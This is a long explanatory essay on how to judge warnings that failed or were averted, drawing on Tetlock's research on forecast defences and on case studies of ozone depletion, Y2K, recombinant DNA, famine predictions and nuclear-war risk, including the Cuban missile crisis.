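Claiming to have been almost right is one of seven defences of failed forecasts that Tetlock had catalogued by the time of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each defence can be true, so a judge needs a way to test them.

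| Defence | The expert's claim | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The forecast applied only if something else happened first, and it didn't | See whether the original forecast stated the condition |
| Outside shock | An event beyond the theory's scope upset everything | Ask whether the expert would have excused a rival on the same grounds |
| Almost right | The predicted outcome nearly happened | Look for evidence of how close it came |
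| Wrong only on timing | It will still happen | Check for a deadline, or set one now |
| Unpredictable world | Nobody can forecast such things | Compare the confidence of the original forecast |
| The right mistake | Erring in this direction was safer | See whether the expert mentioned the cost of each error beforehand |
| Unlikely outcome | The forecast was only a probability, and the less likely thing happened | Score many of the expert's forecasts together |

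People who warned of dangers that did not materialize use the same arguments. For example, defenders of the German forest warnings use the first argument when they reply that the predictions assumed no cut in emissions.

Sceptics can use the same defences after a disaster they had dismissed. They can say that a freak event caused it, or that they had only called it unlikely. The sign of bias in Tetlock's work was that experts applied these arguments unevenly. Those whose forecasts had failed found good reasons to call the test unfair, while those whose forecasts had come true saw much less need to ask whether they had been lucky.

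However, experts who judge close calls by a theory are not always biased. A physicist is right to use theory to dismiss a report that a perpetual motion machine nearly worked. Likewise, an expert with good independent evidence that the Soviet system was stable should need more persuading that it nearly collapsed in some earlier crisis. Tetlock acknowledged that the same behaviour could look like closed-mindedness or like a sensible reliance on well-tested principles. Telling which it is requires knowing how good the evidence for the theory was before the case arose.

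### The Cuban missile crisis, asked both ways

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied this problem in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They first examined how experts' general beliefs correlated with their views on particular episodes. Experts who believed that nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation, reliably stops nuclear powers from attacking each other were more likely to dismiss claims that the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear.

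An expert can dispute a claimed close call at several points. Take the claim that if President Kennedy had listened to his more aggressive advisers in October 1962, the United States would have attacked Cuba and nuclear war would have followed. One expert may say that Kennedy was never going to listen to them. Another may accept that he might have, but deny that an attack on Cuba would have led to nuclear war. A third may accept some fighting but hold that both governments would soon have pulled back, returning history to much the same course. An expert who believes deterrence is robust has reason to favour the second or third reply. The correlation between trusting deterrence and doubting close calls can't show whether such experts are protecting the theory or applying it correctly. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who finds the close calls unconvincing has a reason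 to trust deterrence.

The experiments avoided that difficulty because they tested whether experts' answers were consistent, which can be done without knowing the true probability of war. In the first experiment, Tetlock and Lebow asked 76 experts when some form of peaceful ending to the missile crisis had become inevitable, and how likely such an ending had been on each earlier day. They also asked when every more violent ending had become impossible, and how likely those endings had been on each earlier day. Some experts answered the question about peace first, and the rest started with the one about violence.

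On any given day the crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, and it could not do both. The two probabilities therefore have to add up to 1:

P(peace) + P(violence) = 1.

If the order of the questions made no difference, the first group's average probability of peace and the second group's average probability of violence would also add up to 1, apart from chance differences between the groups. They added up to 1.19 on average. Either the experts who had just been thinking about how peace came about gave peace too much probability, or those who had been thinking about war gave war too much, or both did, but the total doesn't show which.

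Suppose that on a particular day the first group put the probability of peace at 0.70 and the second put the probability of violence at 0.49. Someone who asked only the first question would report a 30 per cent risk of violence, rather than the second group's 49 per cent. A difference that large would be enough to change many verdicts on whether people at the time were right to be afraid.

In the second experiment, Tetlock and Lebow examined what happens when experts consider the alternatives in more detail. Some experts gave a single probability for all the violent endings together. Others divided these endings into six kinds, according to whether the fighting stayed in the region or spread, how many people it killed and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. They judged each kind separately. The six probabilities added up to much more than the single figure, and adding the probability of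 peace brought the total to well above 1.

Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. "A more violent ending" is vague, but an air strike followed by a Soviet move against Berlin is easy to picture, and people tend to give each thing they can picture some probability of its own. An expert who puts violence as a whole at 25 per cent might put each of the six kinds at 8 per cent, without noticing that these add up to 48. Listing the kinds can help if it reminds the expert of a forgotten path to war, because the original 25 per cent was then too low. But the expert must then lower the probability of peace to match, and the experts in the experiment did not lower it enough.

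Experts looking back can therefore make two opposite errors. They may see the past as inevitable, so that a danger that did not lead to disaster seems never to have been serious. Or they may give too much probability to alternatives that did not happen, because each makes a plausible story. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes, the more open-minded group, were less inclined to dismiss close calls, but unpacking the alternatives into specific scenarios inflated their probability estimates more, so a panel of open-minded experts would not automatically give a fair verdict on a disaster that didn't happen.

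### What might help

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a retrospective on the 1975 experiments, reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but suggests that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. One way to try this is to ask judges to explain how the opposite result could have come about. Slovic and Fischhoff did so in 1977 with people judging the results of scientific experiments, and it reduced the bias without removing it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues replicated the basic finding of that study with 608 people and got an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Explaining the opposite result is also a mild form of unpacking, so a judge who does too much of it could overestimate how likely that result was.

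Records made before the outcome is known are more reliable. They can be used to correct false memories like those Fischhoff and Beyth found after Nixon's trips. They also settle some of the arguments in Tetlock's list, since a forecast with stated conditions and a deadline leaves less to argue about later. A useful record would also include the reasons for the forecast and the evidence that would change it, as Neustadt and Fineberg wanted from the swine flu advisers. Most past warnings included none of this. Newspapers and minutes preserve the wording, but anyone now interpreting "a serious risk" in a warning from 1962 already knows the outcome.

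Another remedy is to use judges who don't know the outcome. An organiser gives them the evidence that was available on a certain date and asks whether it supported the warning. This removes both hindsight bias and outcome bias if the documents are chosen fairly. But if the person choosing them knows the outcome, documents that point towards it may seem more relevant, just as the students who thought Britain had won saw more significance in its officers' caution. The method works best for obscure cases, which is why Fischhoff chose little-known events. Judges will already know the outcome of an event as famous as the Cuban missile crisis, but forecasters can still compete to predict the contents of undiscovered documents about such events.

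Asking the question both ways is easy and works even for famous cases, where the experts already know the outcome. Half the panel estimates the chance that things would go well, the other half estimates the chance that they would go badly, and the organiser checks whether the two averages add up to 1. With the illustrative figures above, the organiser would report that the probability of peace was between 0.51 and 0.70, depending on the wording. Averaging the two gives about 0.6, but the range is more informative because it shows how much the wording affected the estimate. The check can't detect a mistake that both halves of the panel share. If they all underestimated how often commanders acted without orders, their answers could add up to exactly 1 and still be far too optimistic.

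## Warnings that were acted on: ozone, Y2K, recombinant DNA and famine

In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that the ozone hole and acid rain had never been much to worry about, since people no longer talked about them. Both problems had shrunk after governments acted on them, so his argument illustrates the preparedness paradox, in which people underestimate a danger because it was successfully averted. A self-defeating prediction, which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true, does not always lead to this mistake. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall, so they mend their ways and God spares it. If they understand why they survived, they have not underestimated the danger.

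People can also use these ideas to defend a bad warning. A villager who beats a drum every night to keep tigers away can point to the absence of tigers. To tell whether the drum did anything, we have to estimate

harm prevented = *H*₀ − *H*₁,

where *H*₀ is the harm that would have happened without the action and *H*₁ is the harm that did happen. People can often measure *H*₁, so most of the uncertainty is in *H*₀. The answer also depends on which action we imagine away. Without a particular treaty, governments might have signed a weaker one a few years later. Without the original warning, they might have noticed the danger much later.

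Four well-known warnings each allow a different way of estimating *H*₀.

| Warning | Way of estimating the harm without action | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Simulate an atmosphere in which emissions kept growing | The model's chemistry and its emissions are both realistic |
| Y2K | Look at countries and organisations that prepared little | They gained nothing from other people's repairs |
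| Recombinant DNA | Test the suspected hazard directly | The tests cover the experiments that people feared |
| Famine | See whether food production was already rising | The earlier trend would have continued |

### Ozone: simulating the world without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and soon gives it up again:

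Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is then free to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Manufacturers replied that this was an unproven theory, and for a decade they had a reasonable case. Nobody had yet seen a clear loss of ozone, and the US National Academy of Sciences kept changing its estimate of the eventual loss, which fell from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. A sceptic in 1984 could fairly have said that the danger was shrinking as the science improved.

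The next year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Some researchers suggested natural causes, such as changing winds. In 1987 NASA flew instruments into the hole and found that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose sharply just where ozone fell, which the chlorine theory predicted and the rival theories could not explain well. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, and in 1988 it announced that it would. Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than many had feared, so manufacturers had less reason to keep disputing the science. A few critics were still disputing it at a congressional hearing in September 1995, a month before Molina, Rowland and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

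The 1974 warning correctly identified chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a threat to the ozone layer, but it did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole. The early models left out the ice clouds that form in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere and make chlorine far more destructive there.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs and similar chemicals, in 1987. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated these chemicals and their production grew by 3 per cent a year. In that world, the ozone layer loses 17 per cent of its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. Surprisingly, the air over the tropics also becomes cold enough in the 2050s for ozone-destroying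 clouds to form, and ozone in the lower stratosphere there falls almost to zero. NASA Earth Observatory quotes one of the modellers, Richard Stolarski, as saying the exact quantities might be wrong but the basic result was clear.

The chemistry in such models is well tested, but the assumed growth in emissions is more doubtful. Growth of 3 per cent a year from 1987 would have multiplied production tenfold by 2065. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, thought it unlikely that governments would have let emissions grow that fast until mid-century while the evidence of damage mounted. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. The figure of 67 per cent assumes that nobody ever responds, so it probably overstates what the treaty alone prevented.

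Chipperfield and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking what the treaty had prevented by 2013. They ran a chemical model twice with the actual weather, once with the real concentrations of the gases and once with production growing by 3 per cent a year after 1987. The first run closely matched satellite measurements, which is a good reason to trust the second. Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013. A hole would also have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011, with ozone falling below 120 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. Satellites recorded a low there of around 230, just above the 220 that defines a hole. In Britain, sunburning radiation would have been more than 14 per cent stronger.

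These numbers still depend on assumed emissions, but the assumption matters much less over 26 years than over 78. It may even be too cautious, because the gases were increasing by 3.7 to 4 per cent a year before the controls, according to *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019).

McKenzie and colleagues also examined ultraviolet radiation, the main reason people worry about ozone loss. In two simulations of a world without the treaty, the ultraviolet index at mid-latitudes rose by about 20 per cent between the early 1990s and the late 2010s. Measurements at clean-air sites around the world showed almost no change over about twenty years. Good measurements began only in the early 1990s, so they can't directly confirm the increase that probably took place in the 1980s.

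Estimating illness from radiation is harder, because the number of cases depends on clouds, people's habits in the sun, and cancers that take decades to appear. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the treaty would prevent very roughly 2 million cases of skin cancer by 2030.

An international panel assesses the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 it expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continued, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The panel has since published the executive summary of its next assessment. The full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

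The ozone layer has not fully recovered, and the treaty still exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues dispute that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they put the leak rate at about 3.6 per cent, found that use of these raw materials rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and estimate that the leaks could delay recovery at mid-latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Without the delay, the recovery date would be 2066, so the study must define recovery more strictly than the forecast of recovery by 2040 does.

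The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence either way. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes to an unusually strong ring of winds around the South Pole. The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

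Experts agree more about ozone than about most averted dangers, partly because prevention came late. The hole had already opened, and it still returns every spring, so scientists can measure both the damage and the chemical that causes it. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, there might have been no hole, and much less evidence that Molina and Rowland were right.

### Y2K: comparing those who prepared with those who didn't

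Many early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999, a program calculating the age of a loan made in 1995 would subtract 95 from 99 and correctly get four years, but in 2000 it would subtract 95 from 00 and get minus 95. Some programs also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year. The engineer Peter de Jager drew wide attention to the two-digit problem in 1993 with his article *Doomsday 2000*. By the end of the decade, others were predicting power cuts, bank failures and accidental missile launches.

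The Y2K fault was real. In the mid-1990s a grocery in Michigan found that its new tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000, and its suppliers later settled a lawsuit. A related mistake shut down the computers that controlled an aluminium smelter in New Zealand at midnight on 31 December 1996, because nobody had programmed them for the 366th day of a leap year. Some of the smelting cells overheated beyond repair. A smelter in Tasmania that used the same software failed two hours later, when it was midnight there.

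The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, or roughly $360 per person. Worldwide estimates ran from $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are rough, partly because many organisations replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway and counted the whole cost as Y2K spending.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Y2K, unlike ozone depletion, has something like a control group, because some countries and organisations prepared much less than others. Italy, Russia and much of eastern Europe started late and spent little, and foreign governments warned travellers about some of these places. Many small businesses and schools did almost nothing. All of these fared about as well as organisations that had spent heavily. The Australian economist John Quiggin used this comparison in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) to argue that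 most of his country's spending had been unnecessary. He thought it would have been cheaper to repair the most important systems and fix the rest only when they failed.

The comparison is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions. If the fault could have brought down any large economy that neglected it, at least one of the late starters should have suffered badly. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the repairs as a whole were needed, because those who did little still benefited from other people's work. Suppose a thousand companies use the same payroll program. One company spends $1 million on checking it, the other 999 spend nothing, and the supplier sends a corrected version to everyone. In January all the companies pay their staff on time. Comparing them correctly suggests that the $1 million was wasted, but it can't show whether the supplier's correction was needed,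 because every company received it.

Countries that prepared late could also copy methods that others had spent years developing and concentrate on the systems that had proved vulnerable elsewhere. Many relied less on computers and still had staff who knew how to do the work by hand.

Engineers who worked on the repairs reply that they found and fixed serious faults. Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K work for the accounting firm Deloitte, argued in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, that the world had come close to serious disruption. Thomas and others point to errors that the repairs missed. In the last days of 1999, thousands of British card machines stopped working because they checked dates four days ahead. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Two had abortions as a result,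 and four who had been told their risk was low had babies with the condition.

These cases show that Y2K faults could do real harm, but not how much harm the repairs prevented. Working that out would require a list of the faults engineers corrected, with an estimate of what each would have done and how quickly staff would have noticed it. The faults varied widely in severity, since a clerk can reissue a bill dated 1900, but a bank that can't process payments for a week may fail. Most organisations kept no such list that outsiders could examine, and both they and their consultants had reasons to describe the work as essential.

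Experts still disagree partly because they are judging different things. Thomas mainly defends the repair of important software, while Quiggin mainly criticises the attempt to check everything, so both may be right. The evidence supports repairing bank systems, telephone networks and widely shared programs in advance, because a failure would have spread quickly. It gives much less support to paying consultants to inspect a school's photocopiers. Nobody can now work out how the $100 billion was divided between these two kinds of work.

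People making decisions about Y2K in 1998 also didn't know, as their critics do now, that those who hadn't prepared would be fine. A manager was also far more likely to lose a job over a failure than over an unnecessary inspection. This explains some of the excess but doesn't fully justify it, because engineers could test a sample of machines by setting their clocks forward. Where such tests found nothing serious, managers had good reason to stop.

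### Recombinant DNA: testing the hazard itself

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment, those with tumour viruses and those with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance.

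Scientists largely observed the pause until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the suspected risk. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that nobody should yet attempt certain experiments, such as those with highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976.

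Researchers could test the danger of recombinant DNA directly. British scientists swallowed *E. coli* K-12, the strain that most laboratories used, and found that it survived only briefly in the gut. At the NIH, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues then deliberately tried to produce the feared accident. They inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into laboratory bacteria and gave mice the living bacteria in food or by injection. The mice did not become infected, although polyoma itself infects mice very easily. The team published these results in 1979.

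Martin and Rowe tested only one virus in laboratory bacteria, so their result didn't show what would happen in every possible experiment. But they had deliberately chosen a case in which an infection would be easy to detect, and their result agreed with other findings that K-12 was weak. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment.

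Relaxing the rules provided a second, much larger test. If the strict rules had been preventing outbreaks, outbreaks should have begun once most laboratories stopped following them. Scientists have since done an enormous amount of this work over more than forty years, with no known epidemic from it. For ordinary gene splicing, *H*₀ was therefore close to zero, and so was the harm that the precautions prevented. The test doesn't cover experiments that remained under strict control, and the general idea that adding a gene could make a microbe more dangerous was sound. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a single gene to mousepox virus and accidentally created a strain that killed even some vaccinated mice.

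The precautions hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, but the rules required a level of containment that they could not find in the United States. They took the work to Porton Down, a British laboratory built for research on biological weapons, where contamination ruined the experiment. A rival group working with the company Genentech succeeded first by making the gene from laboratory chemicals, a method the rules did not cover.

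People who had called for the pause later disagreed about it. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter, but within a few years he publicly regretted it and called the danger imaginary. Berg continued to defend the pause. In *Nature* in 2008, he accepted that the feared harm had never appeared, but argued that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that this had allowed the research to flourish. He had a personal stake in that conclusion, and it is hard to test. The meeting at Asilomar had not reassured everyone, since the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium afterwards, in 1976.

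In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Many saw the original meeting as a precedent for dealing with newer dangers, such as "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which the immune system might fail to recognise. Few treated it as a simple false alarm, though participants also criticised it for giving people outside science so little say. The 2025 organisers included biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had kept off the agenda, in one of the meeting's five main themes.

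The 1974 warning was reasonable when made, even though the main hazard turned out to be negligible. Berg and his colleagues described a specific way harm could happen, nobody had the data to rule it out, and they asked for a pause of months while others investigated. The strictest rules, which lasted several years after Asilomar, are harder to justify. The NIH could have shortened that period by ordering the polyoma experiments sooner, since they needed no new scientific discovery.

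### Famine: checking what was already happening

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. He also doubted that India could ever feed itself.

There were good reasons for concern. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, the fastest rate ever recorded, and India had needed huge shipments of American wheat after its harvests failed in 1965 and 1966. But far fewer people died than Ehrlich predicted. Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, mainly in Bangladesh and Cambodia, where war, floods and government policy were major causes. Even if the total was 5 million and "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, the forecast was forty times too high. The total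 would be much larger if it included all the children who died of diseases that hunger makes worse, but such deaths had been common long before 1968, and the book predicted a sudden catastrophe.

Some of Ehrlich's supporters say that his warning helped to prevent the famine. But Ehrlich said that the deaths would happen despite any emergency programme, so if a response did prevent them, that part of his forecast was wrong. The book may still have done some good, so the timing of the response is worth checking.

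The extra food came mainly from new crop varieties, together with more fertiliser and irrigation. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had begun work on wheat in Mexico in 1944. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the resulting seed in 1966, the year a research institute in the Philippines released a high-yielding rice called IR8. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. An American official, William Gaud, was already calling these changes a "Green Revolution" in March 1968. New varieties usually take around ten years to develop, so breeders could not have produced the 1970 wheat in response to a book published in 1968.

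World figures show the same thing. The average cereal yield was about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961, 1.7 in 1968 and 2.2 in 1980, an increase of roughly 0.04 tonnes a year both before and after the book appeared. If the warning had caused much of the improvement, growth should have sped up some years later. The trend alone can't rule out a smaller effect, since the early gains might have slowed without new research money, which fear of famine may have helped to raise.

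The warning could also have worked by persuading people to have fewer children, but this would have been too slow to prevent a famine in the 1970s. About 120 million babies were born each year, so cutting births by a tenth for five years would have meant 60 million fewer small children in a world of 4 billion people, a reduction of 1.5 per cent. Small children also eat less than adults. Fear of overpopulation also did harm. During a state of emergency in India, officials sterilised about 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force. Ehrlich's book was only one source of that fear, so it deserves only a small share of the credit or blame for what governments did about population.

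Warnings of famine may have prevented a great deal of suffering, although the best-known one came too late to do so. Earlier worry about hunger and population growth helped persuade the Rockefeller and Ford foundations to pay for crop research from the 1940s to the 1960s. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have been eating 13 to 14 per cent fewer calories by 2000.

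Ehrlich's concern about food was reasonable in 1968, but the news already available of record harvests and new seeds should have made him less sure that no programme could help. In a 2009 essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*, he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, admitted that they had underestimated the Green Revolution, but wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the future. That is close to the "wrong only on timing" defence in Tetlock's list, and nobody can test it without a new deadline.

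### The bet on metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make resources cheaper as the population grew. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the $1,000 basket cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less they would pay Simon. By September 1990 the real prices of all five metals had fallen. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the real price of the basket had fallen by about 58 per cent.

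People often cite the bet as proof that Simon was right about population, but the result depended heavily on the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of oil shocks and inflation, and they fell when the world economy slowed. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists tested the same wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won about six times in ten.

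That doesn't show that Ehrlich was right either. Most of those periods overlap, so a single price boom can produce ten winning bets in a row. The years from 1900 to 2008 contain only ten full decades that don't overlap, and winning six out of ten is about what coin tosses would produce. Metal prices depend on wars, recessions and cartels as well as scarcity. Most importantly, the bet didn't measure food supply. Copper could have doubled in price while everyone had enough to eat, or become cheaper during a famine because demand for it fell.

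## Warnings of a catastrophe that has not come: nuclear war

In December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow warned American scientists that if the nuclear arms race went on, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty. His forecast, like Ehrlich's, had a deadline and failed. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. A defender could point out, however, that governments signed treaties limiting nuclear tests in 1963 and the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968.

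Most people who warn of nuclear war make the weaker claim that the chance in any one year is small but the risk accumulates over time. Eight decades without such a war can't refute that claim, and they are poor evidence of how large the yearly chance has been.

### What eighty quiet years can show

If the chance of nuclear war is *r* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet years is

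(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Annual risk | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 0.09 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.45 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 10% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war all but rule out an annual risk of 10 per cent, but they are only about twice as probable if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. Someone who at first found those two figures equally credible should now give the lower one a 67 per cent chance of being the better estimate. It would take about 250 years without a nuclear war to favour it by 10 to 1. The difference matters because, at 1 per cent a year, a war in the next century is more likely than not.

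Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University, looks for more evidence of the risk of nuclear war in the years that passed without one. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but a coin that teeters on its edge before falling is a worse sign than one that drops flat at once. Hellman takes the method from engineering and illustrates it with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who counted only crashes would have thought it the safest plane in the world, even though the burst tyres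 and punctured tanks, the first two steps towards a crash, were reason to worry.

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) estimates that the risk of a major nuclear war before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was about 1 per cent a year, give or take a factor of three. He excludes 10 per cent because the chance of sixty years without a war would then have been only 1 in 400. He excludes 0.1 per cent because at that level of risk the world should last about 1,000 years. He would expect ten to twenty crises as bad as the 1962 Cuban one in that time, and he doubts that humanity would survive so many.

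His lower limit is the weaker of the two. Hellman thinks a crisis like Cuba has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war. If the chance is exactly 10 per cent, one such crisis every sixty years gives an average risk of only 0.17 per cent a year. To get 1 per cent a year from these crises alone, each would need a 60 per cent chance of war, which is higher than anything President Kennedy suggested. Smaller crises and false alarms add to the risk, so 1 per cent may still be right, but the argument doesn't exclude 0.2 per cent. Much of the argument depends on how close the world came to war in 1962.

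### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy discussed them in secret with a group of advisers, the ExComm, for most of a week. He then announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them.

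The Americans who took part in the Cuban missile crisis later disagreed about how dangerous it had been, and Hellman compares their estimates. According to Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, the president put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put them at 1 in 100. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had feared he would not live to see another Saturday night.

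The estimates differ partly because Kennedy spoke of war and Dillon of a nuclear exchange. If Bundy also meant nuclear war, his figure is consistent with Kennedy's only if a war over Cuba had a 2 or 3 per cent chance of turning nuclear, which is hard to believe. The peaceful ending doesn't settle the matter, since it was only 1.5 to 2 times as likely under Bundy's figure as under Kennedy's. The participants also had reputations to consider, because a greater danger makes Kennedy's handling of the crisis look more impressive.

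Until the mid-1980s most accounts treated the crisis as a triumph of skilled management. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, traces this view to books by Kennedy's aides Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger and by the president's brother Robert. On 27 October Kennedy sent Robert to promise to give up American missiles in Turkey in exchange for the Soviet ones, on condition that the Soviets kept the promise secret. In their books, he refused this exchange. Only about half of his top advisers knew about the promise, and it stayed secret for about 25 years.

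That disclosure makes deliberate war look less likely than the official story had implied, because a president willing to trade was less likely to attack. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, added in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a way to accept a public trade through the United Nations. Other disclosures make war look more likely, because they concern events that neither leader controlled. During the crisis, Bernstein reports, American commanders sent a high nuclear alert over open channels and test-fired a long-range missile from California. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to help it. The ExComm had hardly discussed the chance of such errors. McNamara eventually concluded that leaders can't manage such a crisis and have to avoid getting into one.

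In 1992 a Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, disclosed at a conference in Havana that Soviet forces in Cuba had also had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The Americans who advocated an invasion, including Kennedy early in the crisis, had not known this. Kennedy's staff prepared a version of his televised speech announcing that air strikes on Cuba had taken place. Hellman quotes McNamara's later judgement that an invasion force would "almost surely" have met nuclear fire.

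That may be too strong. Gribkov first said that the local commander could have used the weapons without asking Moscow, but Soviet orders that came to light later show that Moscow told him on 22 October to leave nuclear weapons out of any defence, and repeated the ban on 27 October. Still, these orders are limited evidence of what officers would have done if an American army had landed and their communications had been cut.

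Participants at another Havana conference, in 2002, heard about the Soviet submarine B-59. American destroyers had hunted it on 27 October, dropping small explosive charges to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and told his men to ready the torpedo, but that a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. There is little dispute about the hunt or the torpedo, but Savitsky's order is less certain because the story depends largely on Orlov, and other Soviet submariners doubted it. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby.

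Hellman suggests that if the reports are correct, the chance that the crew would use the torpedo was around 25 per cent, since one of the two officers wanted to. Two officers are a tiny sample, and one torpedo might not have led to general war. If there is an even chance that Savitsky gave the order, and an even chance that a nuclear attack on a destroyer would have escalated to full-scale war, then the risk of such a war from this incident was 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. That is below Hellman's minimum for the whole crisis but six times Bundy's figure, and it comes from a single event that Bundy didn't know about at the time.

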